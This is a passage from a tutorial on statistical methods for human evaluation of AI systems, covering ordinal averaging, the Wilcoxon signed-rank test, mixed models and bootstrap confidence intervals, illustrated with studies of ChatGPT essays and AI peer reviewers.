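The human consultations have a similar problem. Seventeen audiologists produced all 58, so some cases share an audiologist, and the test over cases does not account for differences between audiologists.

### Whether averaging ordinal scores can reverse a preference

So far, the mean itself has gone unquestioned. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that it can put two systems in the wrong order. They borrow the idea of utility from economics, meaning how good an output is in a reader's own opinion. Even if readers see the steps of a five-point scale as equal, they must turn a finely graded opinion into a whole number. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky model this as rounding up, so that any opinion above 2 and up to 3 becomes a 3. Suppose each system produces two outputs:

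| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X, reader's opinion | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| System X, rating | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| System Y, reader's opinion | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| System Y, rating | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The reader thinks X is better by 0.3 points on average but rates Y 0.5 points higher, because rounding added 0.1 to X's average and 0.9 to Y's. In general, the order reverses when the true gap is smaller than the difference between the two systems' average rounding errors. Rounding adds less than one point to any score, so the order can reverse only when the true gap is below one point, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that new systems are often only slightly better than old ones.

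The proof is sound, but it does not show how often reversals happen. In this example, X's outputs are all just below a boundary and Y's are all just above one. If both systems' outputs are spread over several points of the scale, rounding adds about half a point to each, which mostly cancels when the two are compared. Averaging several raters probably helps too, since people are unlikely to draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in exactly the same place.

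Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also object to averaging across people. If one rater uses all of a 100-point scale and another uses only a small part of it, the first rater's preferences count for more in the average. Citing an earlier proof, they say that such averages are valid if raters agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give those the same scores. Reference translations might come close to ensuring this, but stories have no agreed best output. Even with a single rater, an average lets good outputs make up for a terrible one, whereas someone choosing a chatbot for the public might reject any system that is occasionally offensive.

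Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the usual method of averaging ratings with 90 crowdworkers, who each read stories written for five prompts by four sizes of GPT-3 and by a human. The crowdworkers rated the stories from 1 to 5 and also estimated the chance that one writer was better than another. Based on earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected five results. Each of the three larger models should beat the next size down, the human should beat the smallest model, and raters should have no preference between the human and the largest model. The estimated chances matched all five expected results, while the average ratings matched two.

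This is weaker evidence of reversal than it may seem. The ratings put the four models in the expected order, but two of the gaps, of 0.32 and 0.24 points, were not significant. The only result in an unexpected direction was a preference for the largest model over the human writer. The prediction of no preference rested on a study in which people couldn't tell the two kinds of text apart, but these crowdworkers may really have preferred the model's stories. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out low power as an explanation, reporting that all their tests had power close to 1. But when a difference is not significant, the estimated power to detect a difference of that size is at most about one half, so their figure can't be right for the two non-significant gaps.

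Psychologists have had a version of this dispute since 1946, when S. S. Stevens argued that means are improper for ordinal data. In Stevens's view, a conclusion from such data should survive any recoding that keeps the order of the values. Suppose A's ratings are 3 and 3, and B's are 2 and 5. B has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. But if the step from 2 to 3 is worth two units and each step above it half a unit, A has the higher mean.

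Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, sets out the case against Stevens's rule. Tests such as the *t*-test make assumptions about how errors are distributed, but rarely about the level of measurement. A researcher may also want to draw conclusions only about the scale used, not about what would happen if its top two categories were renumbered 1,000 and 1,002. Stevens himself conceded that the "illegal" use of means often led to fruitful results.

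Williams does not conclude that ordinal data are harmless. On a scale capped at 5, a rater who wants to score an output higher must still give it a 5. If one system produces more such outputs than its rival, the cap lowers its scores more, and the measured difference between the two systems is biased. This matters for AI systems that score close to the top.

Readers can use the full distribution of ratings to check whether the spacing of the scale could change the order of two systems. If A's share of ratings at or above each point on the scale is at least as large as B's, no renumbering that keeps the points in order can give B the higher mean. If A has the larger share at some points and B at others, as when A is rated 3 and 3 and B is rated 2 and 5, the ranking depends on the distances between points.

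### Alternatives to the mean

The median is the standard choice for anyone who accepts Stevens's rule. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the median rating for ordinal scales and the majority label for categories in measuring how much people agree about an item. With three raters, the median ignores how far the other two scores lie from the middle one. This protects the result against one eccentric rater but creates ties. Scores of 2, 4 and 4 have the same median as scores of 4, 4 and 5, although their means differ by one point.

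A majority vote discards even more. In the running example, most raters prefer A on tasks 3, 5, 6 and 7 and B on task 4. The other three tasks have no majority. On task 8, the mean favours B by two thirds of a point, entirely because rater 3 put B three points ahead. The vote improves on the mean there if rater 3 made a mistake, but not if rater 3 noticed a serious fault in A's output. Elangovan and colleagues stress that when people judge something like readability, disagreement can reflect real differences in perception. Any single summary of the scores, including the mean, hides those differences.

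Standardising each rater's scores means subtracting that rater's own average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. In a crossed design, leniency has already cancelled, so only the division affects a comparison of systems. It gives less weight to raters who use a wide range of scores, which helps if they exaggerate but does harm if they notice more than other raters. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that standardising can't repair unequal steps between the points of a scale. In a partly crossed design, a rater who happened to receive weak outputs will have a low average, and standardising will raise their scores as if they had been severe.

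A mixed model keeps the individual ratings and estimates the sources of variation together. The difference between systems is a fixed effect, and tasks and raters are random effects. The model must let the difference between systems vary by task and by rater to account for all the terms in the variance formula. Statisticians call these random slopes. Many researchers include only random intercepts, which allow some tasks to be easier and some raters more lenient. In a crossed design, those effects cancel when systems are compared, but the interactions of system with task and rater do not, and an intercept-only model omits them. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found in simulations that this omission can lead to "catastrophically inflated" rates of false positives.

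Judd and colleagues generally recommend including every random term that the design allows the model to estimate, and dropping the most complex interactions if the software can't fit the model. Mixed models can also handle missing ratings if the gaps are unrelated to what the missing scores would have been. Ordinary mixed models treat the steps between scores as equal. For ordinal data, Williams points to ordered probit models, which assume a continuous opinion behind each rating and estimate the boundaries between categories.

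No statistical model can make up for having too few raters. With only three, the estimate of how much raters in general differ about the systems could easily be zero or several times too large.

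## The signed-rank test over tasks

Averaging the raters' scores leaves one difference between two systems for each task. The signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, checks whether these differences favour one system more than chance would explain. *MiVE* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare its video editing system with rivals. About 30 people rated the edited videos from 1 to 5, and the researchers tested the per-video ratings for 30 simple edits and 30 complex ones. Their system averaged 4.18 against 3.69 for Kling O1, a commercial system, on simple edits (p = 0.0087), and 3.75 against 3.61 on complex edits (p = 0.247). *MiVE* still reports that its system outperformed Kling O1 in human preference on the complex edits, but a gap that small could easily have come from the choice of videos.

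### The calculation on eight tasks

To compare A with B in the running example, the signed-rank test first ranks the eight differences from 1 (smallest) to 8 (largest), ignoring their signs. Tasks 1 and 4 both have a difference of one third, so each gets 1.5, the average of ranks 1 and 2. Such averaged ranks are called midranks.

| Task | A minus B | Rank of size | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
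| 1 | +1/3 | 1.5 | A |
| 4 | −1/3 | 1.5 | B |
| 2 | +2/3 | 3.5 | A |
| 8 | −2/3 | 3.5 | B |
| 5 | +1 | 5 | A |
| 3 | +4/3 | 6 | A |
| 6 | +5/3 | 7 | A |
| 7 | +2 | 8 | A |

The ranks of the tasks that A won add up to 31, and those of the tasks that B won add up to 5.

If the systems were interchangeable, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, whatever its size. Eight tasks have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs. The p-value depends on how many of these give B a rank sum of 5 or less. B wins no tasks in one pattern, and in five it wins a single task with rank 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 or 5. In one more, B wins both tasks with rank 1.5, and in another four it wins one task with rank 1.5 and one with rank 3.5. These 11 patterns, plus the 11 that favour B just as strongly, give an exact two-sided p-value of 22/256, or 0.086.

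A common effect size for this test is the rank-biserial correlation, which is the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total. Here it is (31 − 5)/36 = 0.72, on a scale from −1 to 1. It measures how consistently A wins, with more weight on tasks with larger differences, but not how many points A wins by. A system that won every task by a tenth of a point would score 1, so readers also need the average difference.

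The paired *t*-test over the same tasks gives a similar p-value of about 0.06, because the average difference is 2.26 times its standard error. But the two tests respond differently to extreme values. Suppose A had won task 7 by four points, the most that a five-point scale allows, instead of two. The ranks would not change, so the signed-rank p-value would stay at 0.086. The average difference would rise from 0.75 to 1.00, but the differences would also be more spread out, so the *t*-test's p-value would rise to 0.09 even though A had won by more.

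### What the null hypothesis says

The null hypothesis of the signed-rank test is that the differences are symmetric about zero, meaning A is as likely to win a task by any given margin as to lose it by that margin. This is true if the two systems are interchangeable. The test assumes that the tasks are independent. Since it uses only the task means, it treats the raters as fixed.

The signed-rank test can give a significant result when the averages are equal, although papers often describe it as a comparison of averages. Suppose system A beats system B by a third of a point on 18 of 20 tasks and loses by three points on the other two. A gains six points in total and loses six, so the average difference is zero, but the signed-rank test gives an exact p-value of 0.008 in A's favour. This could happen when one system is usually slightly better than the other but sometimes fails badly.

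Many sources, including *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning classifiers, call it a test of the median instead. Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues (2022), in *The robusTest package*, explain why this is also wrong unless the differences are symmetric. Suppose A wins half of the tasks by margins spread evenly between zero and two points, and loses the other half by no more than a third of a point. The median difference is zero, but A's wins get most of the high ranks, so with enough tasks the test will almost certainly favour A.

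The rank sums count how many pairwise averages of the differences favor each system. In the running example, averaging the two differences for every pair of tasks, and for each task paired with itself, gives 36 averages, of which 30 are positive, four are negative and two are zero. Counting each zero as half a win for each system gives 31 and 5, the same as the rank sums. Ammous and colleagues describe the test as concerning the median of the sum of two differences. Half of that median is called the pseudomedian.

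The median of the 36 averages is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which gives the size of the difference in rating points. In the running example it is 0.75. The ordinary average is also 0.75, but the ordinary median is 0.83. In the example with 20 tasks, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is one third of a point even though the average difference is zero. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate suits a signed-rank test better than a difference in averages because it is based on the same comparisons as the test.

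Even as a test of the pseudomedian, the signed-rank test can give too many false positives. Its p-value is calculated by assuming symmetry, and without symmetry the rank sums can vary more or less than the calculation assumes. Ammous and colleagues offer a corrected version that estimates this variation from the data, but it relies on a large number of observations, so there is little reason to trust it with eight tasks.

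### How much asymmetry matters

Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues that asymmetry should rule the test out for research on search engines, where each search topic plays the part of a task. Urbano simulated 100,000 samples from each of several distributions with an average difference of zero, and counted how often each test gave a significant result at the 0.05 threshold. For a skewed distribution, in which one tail is longer than the other, the false positive rates were as follows:

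| Topics | Paired *t*-test | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

More data makes the problem worse, because the signed-rank test becomes better at detecting the asymmetry. The *t*-test improves with more data, because the average of many differences approaches a normal distribution whatever the shape of their distribution. When the distributions were symmetric but had long tails, several peaks or only a few possible values, both tests' false positive rates stayed close to 5% at 50 topics or more.

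Urbano also found that skewness was common in 53,703 comparisons between real search systems. In further simulations with 50 topics, the signed-rank test's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% only when the skew was mild. The *t*-test's rate also rose, to about 10% under the most extreme skew.

These results are a good reason not to use a signed-rank test for a claim about average ratings. They are weaker evidence against the test itself, because a false positive here means a significant result when the averages are equal. If the claim is only that the systems are not interchangeable, a skewed distribution of differences supports it, and the test's error rate is correct at any sample size. Search scores may also be more skewed than human ratings. Nobody has done a comparable survey of skewness in the task means of human ratings, but a plot of the differences will show whether one system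 has a few very large losses.

Some textbooks advise testing for symmetry first. As *Time for a change* points out, failing to reject symmetry does not prove that the differences are symmetric, and with eight tasks such a test would detect only the most extreme skew.

### Ties and zeros

The standard tables for the signed-rank test assume that no two differences have the same size and that none is zero. Ties and zeros are likely when each score is the average of only a few raters. Three raters on a five-point scale can produce only 13 sizes of difference, from zero to four points in steps of a third. With 20 raters and a scale from 0 to 100, the steps are a twentieth of a point and ties are rare.

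Ties change the p-value slightly. Without them, 10 patterns in one tail would be at least as extreme as a rank sum of 5 on eight tasks, instead of 11, and the p-value would be 0.078 instead of 0.086. Urbano notes that when there are ties or zeros, the usual practice is to replace the exact count with a normal approximation. For the running example, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.068, or 0.079 with a continuity correction. All four p-values are above 0.05, but with other data the choice of calculation could decide whether a result is significant.

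Rounding in software can also break ties by accident. A computer can't store one third exactly, so 11/3 − 10/3 and 4/3 − 1 come out slightly different, and a program may give them separate ranks. If this happened to both ties in the running example, the exact p-value could be anywhere from 0.055 to 0.109. Analysts can avoid this by adding the raters' scores instead of averaging them, because the totals are whole numbers and give the same ranks as exact averages would.

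When the difference on a task is zero, its rank can't be assigned to either system. Wilcoxon recommended dropping such tasks before ranking, and most software still does this by default. John Pratt proposed ranking the zeros along with the other differences and then leaving their ranks out of both sums. Suppose the running example had two more tasks on which A and B tied. Under Wilcoxon's convention, the p-value is still 0.086. Under Pratt's, the two zeros take ranks 1 and 2, so every other rank rises by two. The rank sums become 43 for A and 9 for B, and the p-value is 0.10. Small differences now count for more relative to large ones, which helps B because its two wins were small.

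Pratt proposed the change because dropping zeros can make the p-value fall when the evidence weakens. In one of Pratt's examples, there are 13 differences: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. Dropping the zero gives a two-sided p-value of 0.034. Subtracting half a point from every difference should weaken the case for the first system, but the zero becomes a small loss, the test now includes all 13 differences, and the p-value falls to 0.027. With Pratt's convention, the same subtraction raises the p-value from 0.024 to 0.027. Pratt's method is not always better at detecting real differences, so an analyst should choose a convention before seeing the results and report the number of zeros.

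### The smallest possible p-value

A signed-rank test gives its strongest possible result when one system wins every task. Only one of the 2ⁿ sign patterns is that extreme in each direction, where *n* is the number of tasks with a nonzero difference. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2ⁿ. The last column of this table gives the highest rank sum that the losing system can have if the result is to be significant at 0.05, assuming no ties:

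| Tasks with a nonzero difference | Smallest p-value | Highest rank sum for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | not possible |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 8 |

With five tasks, no result can be significant at 0.05, which is why the false positive rate in Urbano's simulations was zero for five topics. With six tasks, a result is significant only if one system wins all of them, so even one narrow loss prevents significance. Correcting the threshold for many tests makes this limit stricter.

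Zero differences raise the smallest possible p-value because they don't count towards *n*. If the systems tie on three of eight tasks, the minimum is 0.0625. Pratt's convention doesn't lower it, because a zero difference still has no sign to reverse.

The normal approximation can hide the limit. If one system wins all five tasks and no two differences are the same size, the approximation without a continuity correction gives a p-value of 0.043. A paper that reports this figure for five tasks has a result that would not be significant under the exact test.

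The paired *t*-test has no such limit, because it also uses the sizes of the differences. Five wins by almost the same margin can give a very small p-value. But that p-value depends on the assumption that the differences are roughly normal, and five differences are too few to check that.

### Whether the test suits ordinal scores

Human ratings are usually ordinal, and textbooks often recommend the signed-rank test for ordinal data. Syiem and Velloso object that the test subtracts one score from another and ranks the differences, and subtraction makes sense only if the steps of the scale are comparable in size. Suppose A scores 5 and B scores 4 on one task, and A scores 2 and B scores 4 on another. The test ranks the second difference higher. But if raters reserve a 5 for outstanding work, the step from 4 to 5 may be larger than the two steps from 2 to 4 combined, in which case the first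 difference should rank higher.

They count 154 rank-based tests with this problem in their sample of conference papers. When they include tests that compare averages, they conclude that 319 of 527 tests treated ordinal ratings as if the distances between them were measurable.

The test needs less than equal spacing, however. *Time for a change* describes its assumption as comparability of differences "only qualitatively", meaning that the analyst must be able to tell which of two differences is larger but not by how much. Some textbooks accept ordinal scores without this condition. Urbano reviewed 25 textbooks and found one that requires equal intervals and another that requires an "ordered metric" scale, which lies between ordinal and equal-interval scales. The ordered metric scale best describes what the calculation uses, since any spacing that keeps the differences in the same order gives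 the same ranks.

Averaging three raters' scores already relies on the spacing of the scale, so a researcher who accepts task means has little reason to object to subtracting them. The sign test, which only counts how many tasks each system won, has the same problem, because the winner on a task can depend on how the raters' scores are averaged. It also discards a lot of information. In the running example, A wins six of the eight tasks, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.29.

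Analysts can check how much the spacing matters by recoding the original ratings, for example counting a 5 as a 6, and rerunning the signed-rank test. If the conclusion holds for several plausible spacings, the objection matters little in practice.

### Ordinal mixed models

Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link mixed models, which analyse the individual ratings without assigning distances to the steps. They include ordered probit models with random effects, and they assume a continuous opinion behind each rating. The boundaries that separate one rating from the next are called cutpoints, and a five-point scale has four. For the rating that rater *r* gives to system *s* on task *t*, one version is

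$$P(y_{str} \le k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \eta_{str})$$

Here τ_k is the cutpoint between ratings *k* and *k* + 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last term, η, is the sum of the system's quality, the task's easiness, the rater's leniency and their interactions.

Syiem and Velloso illustrate the cutpoints with an example. If 10% of the ratings are 1 and another 15% are 2, the first two cutpoints are at −1.28 and −0.67, because 10% and 25% of a standard normal distribution lie below those values. If a better system then raises opinions by half a standard deviation, the share of 1s falls to about 4%, and the combined share of 1s and 2s falls from 25% to 12%. Fitting the model works backwards from the observed ratings to estimate the cutpoints and the shift together.

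The model can treat both tasks and raters as random, which a signed-rank test on task means cannot do. Syiem and Velloso also say that it has more power than rank-based tests, which is best checked by simulation. In its basic form, though, it assumes that opinions follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both systems, and that every rater uses the same cutpoints apart from an overall shift for leniency. Its result is in standard deviations of opinion, which are harder to explain than rating points. Only ten analyses in Syiem and Velloso's sample used a cumulative link model, with or without random effects.

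The signed-rank test is a reasonable choice for a small study that reports task means, if the claim is that one system tends to beat the other. An ordinal model is better when the individual ratings are available, there are enough raters to treat them as random, and the spacing of the scale could change the result.

### What an unpaired test discards

The signed-rank test is easy to confuse with Wilcoxon's rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores from both systems together without pairing them by task. Suppose B's means on six tasks are 1, 1⅔, 2⅓, 3, 3⅔ and 4⅓, and A scores a third of a point higher on each. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.03 because A scores higher on every task. The rank-sum test gives a p-value of 0.70 because A's and B's scores alternate in the pooled ranking, where the differences between tasks obscure A's small but consistent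 lead.

An early study of ChatGPT may have lost information in this way. Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, took 90 topics from an online forum where students post essays for feedback. Each topic had one student's essay, and the researchers added one from each of two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the essays were matched by topic. The raters were 111 teachers, most of whom scored six randomly chosen essays from 0 to 6 on seven criteria, without being told who or what wrote them. Nearly all the essays received two or three ratings. The paper gives a total of 658 ratings, but its breakdowns by teacher and by essay both add up to 656.

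It is not entirely clear which test the researchers used. The methods section mentions rank-sum tests twice, the second time in a list of software, but the caption of the results table refers to signed-rank tests. A preprint of the same study, *AI, write an essay for me* (2023), contains the same contradiction. The rank-sum test is more likely because it is mentioned in two separate places. The reported effect sizes are larger than the spread of the individual ratings implies, which suggests that the researchers first averaged the ratings of each essay. If so, they could have used 90 differences, one per topic, for every comparison.

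Both versions of ChatGPT scored significantly higher than the students on all seven criteria, after correction for 42 tests. Averaged over all criteria, the students scored 3.69, the older version 4.36 and the newer one 4.68. An unpaired test usually gives p-values that are too large when essays on the same topic tend to get similar scores, so the choice of test is not a good reason to doubt these results.

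Pairing by topic matters more for the comparison between the two versions of ChatGPT. The newer version had the higher average on every criterion, but the difference was significant on only three. The corrected p-values for the other four ranged from 0.055 to 0.105. A paired test might have found more significant differences if the scores of essays on the same topic were closely correlated, but the paper does not report that correlation. The gain may have been small, because the topics were general questions that probably did not differ much in difficulty. Pairing by topic also would not have removed differences in leniency between teachers, since a teacher who rated one essay on a topic usually did not rate the other two. Herbold and colleagues published their data and code, so other researchers can run the paired test.

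## Bootstrap confidence intervals over tasks

A signed-rank test gives a p-value but no range for the size of the difference. Researchers can get such a range from the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The bootstrap treats the tasks in a study as a stand-in for the wider population of tasks and estimates how much the result would change if different tasks had been drawn.

### The resampling procedure

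For two systems rated on the same tasks, the basic version has five steps:

1. For each task, subtract system B's task mean from system A's.
2. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the resample has as many tasks as the study.
3. Average the differences in the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the ends of a 95% interval.

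Because tasks are drawn with replacement, a task can appear several times or not at all. In the running example, one resample might contain tasks 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 and 8, with an average difference of 0.88 points instead of 0.75. Both systems' scores for a task are kept together, because resampling them separately would discard the pairing.

The standard deviation of the resampled averages is the bootstrap standard error. In the running example it is 0.31, compared with 0.33 from the usual formula. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the interval is 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.31, or about 0.14 to 1.36. With only eight tasks, a computer can also go through all 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible draws, which gives exact percentiles of 0.13 and 1.33.

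The *t* interval for the same differences, −0.03 to 1.53, includes zero, which is consistent with the p-values of 0.06 from the *t*-test and 0.086 from the signed-rank test. The bootstrap interval excludes zero, so an analyst who used it as a test would call the difference significant.

### Why the interval is too narrow

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains one reason the bootstrap interval is too narrow. The eight differences lie closer to their own average than to the true average, so their spread understates the spread in the population. The usual formula compensates by dividing the sum of squared deviations by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of tasks. The bootstrap in effect divides by *n*, which multiplies the standard error by √((*n* − 1)/*n*), or 0.94 for eight tasks.

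The percentile bootstrap interval is also narrower because it treats the estimated standard error as if it were known. With eight tasks, a *t* interval allows for the uncertainty in that estimate by extending 2.36 standard errors on each side, while the bootstrap interval extends only about 1.96. Together, the two effects make the bootstrap interval 22% narrower than the *t* interval.

Hesterberg calculated both effects for several sample sizes. The last column gives the resulting coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value, for normally distributed data:

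| Tasks | Shrinkage from dividing by *n* | Shrinkage from using 1.96 | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 93% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 94% |
| 80 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 94% |

The same calculation for eight tasks gives 89%. If the systems were equally good, the interval would exclude zero about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

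Taking more resamples does not correct an interval that is too narrow. The exact percentiles in the running example already use every possible resample, and the interval is still too narrow. More resamples only reduce the random variation between runs. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, so that two people who analyse the same data get nearly the same interval.

Analysts can correct the standard error by drawing *n* − 1 tasks in each resample instead of *n*. With seven draws from the eight tasks, the standard error rises to 0.33. To correct for both causes, Hesterberg proposes an expanded percentile interval, which uses more extreme percentiles. For eight tasks these are roughly the 0.6th and 99.4th, and the interval in the running example becomes −0.04 to 1.50, close to the *t* interval.

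### Percentile, BCa and bootstrap-*t* intervals

Statistical software often offers the BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") interval, which adjusts the percentiles it uses for bias and skewness in the data. The differences in the running example are nearly symmetric, so BCa barely moves the ends of the interval. Hesterberg points out that BCa doesn't adjust for either cause of narrowness. His simulations did not include BCa, but there is little reason to expect it to have good coverage with eight tasks.

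The bootstrap-*t* interval does address the problem. For each resample, the analyst subtracts the original average from the resample's average and divides the difference by the resample's own standard error. The percentiles of these ratios replace the values from a *t* table, so the interval allows for both skewness and uncertainty about the standard error.

In Hesterberg's simulations with normal data, bootstrap-*t* intervals had close to the right coverage even in very small samples, and percentile intervals did poorly. Every method struggled with an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side. Hesterberg estimated how many observations each method needed before its error rate on each side was within 10% of the intended 2.5%:

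| Interval | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap-*t* | 101 |
| Expanded percentile | 2,235 |
| Percentile | 2,383 |
| Ordinary *t* | 4,815 |

These numbers are probably pessimistic for human ratings, because the ends of the scale limit how long a tail can be. Even with exponential data, the ordinary *t* interval was more accurate than the percentile interval for samples of up to 34 observations. People tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones, which Hesterberg calls "backward".

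The bootstrap-*t* can fail in very small studies. With five tasks, one resample in 625 consists of the same task five times. The standard error of such a resample is zero, so its *t* ratio is undefined.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found similar evidence in simulated AI benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, each marked right or wrong. They compared bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples with intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which assume that averages are roughly normally distributed. Both kinds contained the true value too rarely in small samples, including when two models answered the same questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior distribution for the accuracy, did much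 better.

Right-or-wrong marks are harder for the bootstrap to handle than task means. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every resample also has a perfect score, and the bootstrap interval has zero width. Task means vary more, so the advice in the paper's full title, against using the CLT with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", does not apply directly to ratings. But their interval can also have zero width. In the earlier example, A beat B by exactly a third of a point on all six tasks, so the bootstrap interval runs from one third to one third.

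For the average difference over a few dozen tasks, an ordinary *t* interval is simpler than a bootstrap and usually at least as accurate. The bootstrap is more useful for results with no convenient formula, such as the strengths in a Bradley–Terry model. Resampling can also show how few items would have been enough. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues drew smaller sets from 273 rated weather reports for this purpose in *An Empirical Study on the Number of Items in Human Evaluation* (2024). The spread of results across such smaller sets is not a confidence interval for the full study.

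### Resampling tasks, raters or both

Resampling only tasks treats the raters as fixed, as the signed-rank test does. The interval includes the variation from using new raters only if the analyst resamples raters as well.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied a method for resampling both tasks and raters. The data form a table with a row for each task and a column for each rater. The analyst draws rows with replacement, separately draws columns with replacement, and keeps the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. If a task is drawn twice and a rater three times, that rater's score on that task appears six times. The method also works for partly crossed designs. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that a pairing with no data in the original table adds nothing to the resample.

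Using the individual ratings given earlier for the running example, the standard error depends heavily on what the analyst resamples:

| Resampled | What could change in a repeated study | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 pairs of individual ratings | No realistic repetition | 0.28 |
| Tasks | Tasks | 0.31 |
| Raters | Raters | 0.54 |
| Tasks and raters | Both | 0.63 |

Resampling individual pairs has the same flaw as a pooled *t*-test, and the error grows with the size of the data set. In Owen's example of 100 million Netflix film ratings, this method would understate the part of the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,000.

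Two-way resampling is much better but still not exact. With many tasks and many raters, it gets the system-by-task and system-by-rater terms of the variance right but triples the residual term. This usually matters little, because the residual term is the smallest. In the worst case, when tasks and raters make no difference at all, the estimated variance is three times the true variance. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extended the method to three or more factors, where the worst case is more severe. With three factors, the residual term can be seven times its true value.

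McCullagh, in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000), proved that no bootstrap from a broad class can avoid this kind of error in crossed data. Only one unbiased formula for the variance is quadratic in the data and treats all tasks alike and all raters alike. It adds the variation between tasks to the variation between raters and subtracts the residual variation, so it can be negative. Because a bootstrap variance is never negative, no bootstrap can match the formula on every data set.

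*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that two-way resampling is valid for averages when there are many rows and many columns. For a small, fully crossed study, the analyst can use the unbiased formula directly, which gives a standard error of 0.73 in the running example.

Two-way resampling gave only 0.63, although Owen describes it as mildly conservative, meaning that it tends to overstate the variance. That description assumes many tasks and raters. With three raters, the bootstrap shrinks the rater term by a third on average, and here that reduction outweighs the increase from tripling the last term.

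Three raters are too few to resample. Resampling only the raters gives a percentile interval from −0.25 to 2.00. These limits are the lowest and highest of the three raters' average differences, so no bootstrap of these raters could produce a wider interval. A *t* interval over the same three averages runs from −2.10 to 3.60, which better reflects how little we can learn about raters in general from three of them.

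### A study of AI reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used a task-level bootstrap in an evaluation of scientific peer review. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, along with their reviews by human referees. Three AI models, acting as agents with access to each paper's files, wrote one review per paper. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating.

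The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated each correct criticism's significance on three levels and, unless it was insignificant, judged whether it came with enough evidence. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. For each paper, a scientist also picked the best human review as a point of comparison.

Kim and colleagues used the paper as the unit of analysis. They calculated each reviewer's share of fully positive criticisms on each paper, averaged the shares over papers, and built percentile intervals from 10,000 resamples of whole papers. The best human reviews averaged 48.2%, with an interval from 42.2% to 54.3%. The AI models compared with them as follows:

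| AI reviewer | Fully positive | 95% interval | Lead over best human, in points | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 52.3 to 67.4 | 11.6 | 3.0 to 20.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 45.6 to 60.7 | 4.9 | −3.2 to 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 42.7 to 57.7 | 2.0 | −6.7 to 10.6 |

The lead of 11.6 points differs slightly from the gap between the averages because only 81 papers had ratings for both GPT-5.2 and the best human.

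Resampling papers keeps together all the criticisms of one paper, which the same scientist usually rated. Kim and colleagues also give intervals that treat each criticism as independent. For GPT-5.2, that interval is 9 points wide, compared with 15 from resampling papers. Percentile intervals are too narrow, but this hardly matters with about 80 papers, because the expected coverage for normal data is about 94%.

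The intervals cover the variation between papers. Each paper had its own AI reviews and usually only one rater, so that variation includes some of the randomness in the models' output and in the scientists' judgements. This matters because raters often disagreed. Two scientists rated the criticisms of 27 papers, and they gave the same significance level only 60% of the time.

The intervals do not fully account for which scientists did the rating. Each scientist rated 2.4 papers on average, and resampling papers treats a strict scientist's two or three ratings as unrelated. The intervals are therefore likely to be somewhat too narrow, though probably much less so than in a study where the same three people rate everything.

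Bootstrap intervals also leave out any bias that affects all the papers. The researchers limited the AI models to five criticisms per paper but set no limit for the humans, whose reviews contained 8.8 on average. Kim and colleagues call this a stricter bar for the AI models, but it could also have helped the models, because a reviewer limited to five points may leave out the weakest. The papers were also not a random sample of science. Each needed public reviews, a public early draft and a matching expert, and 73 of the 82 came from *Nature Communications*. Resampling these papers can't show how the models would do on other kinds of papers.

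### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

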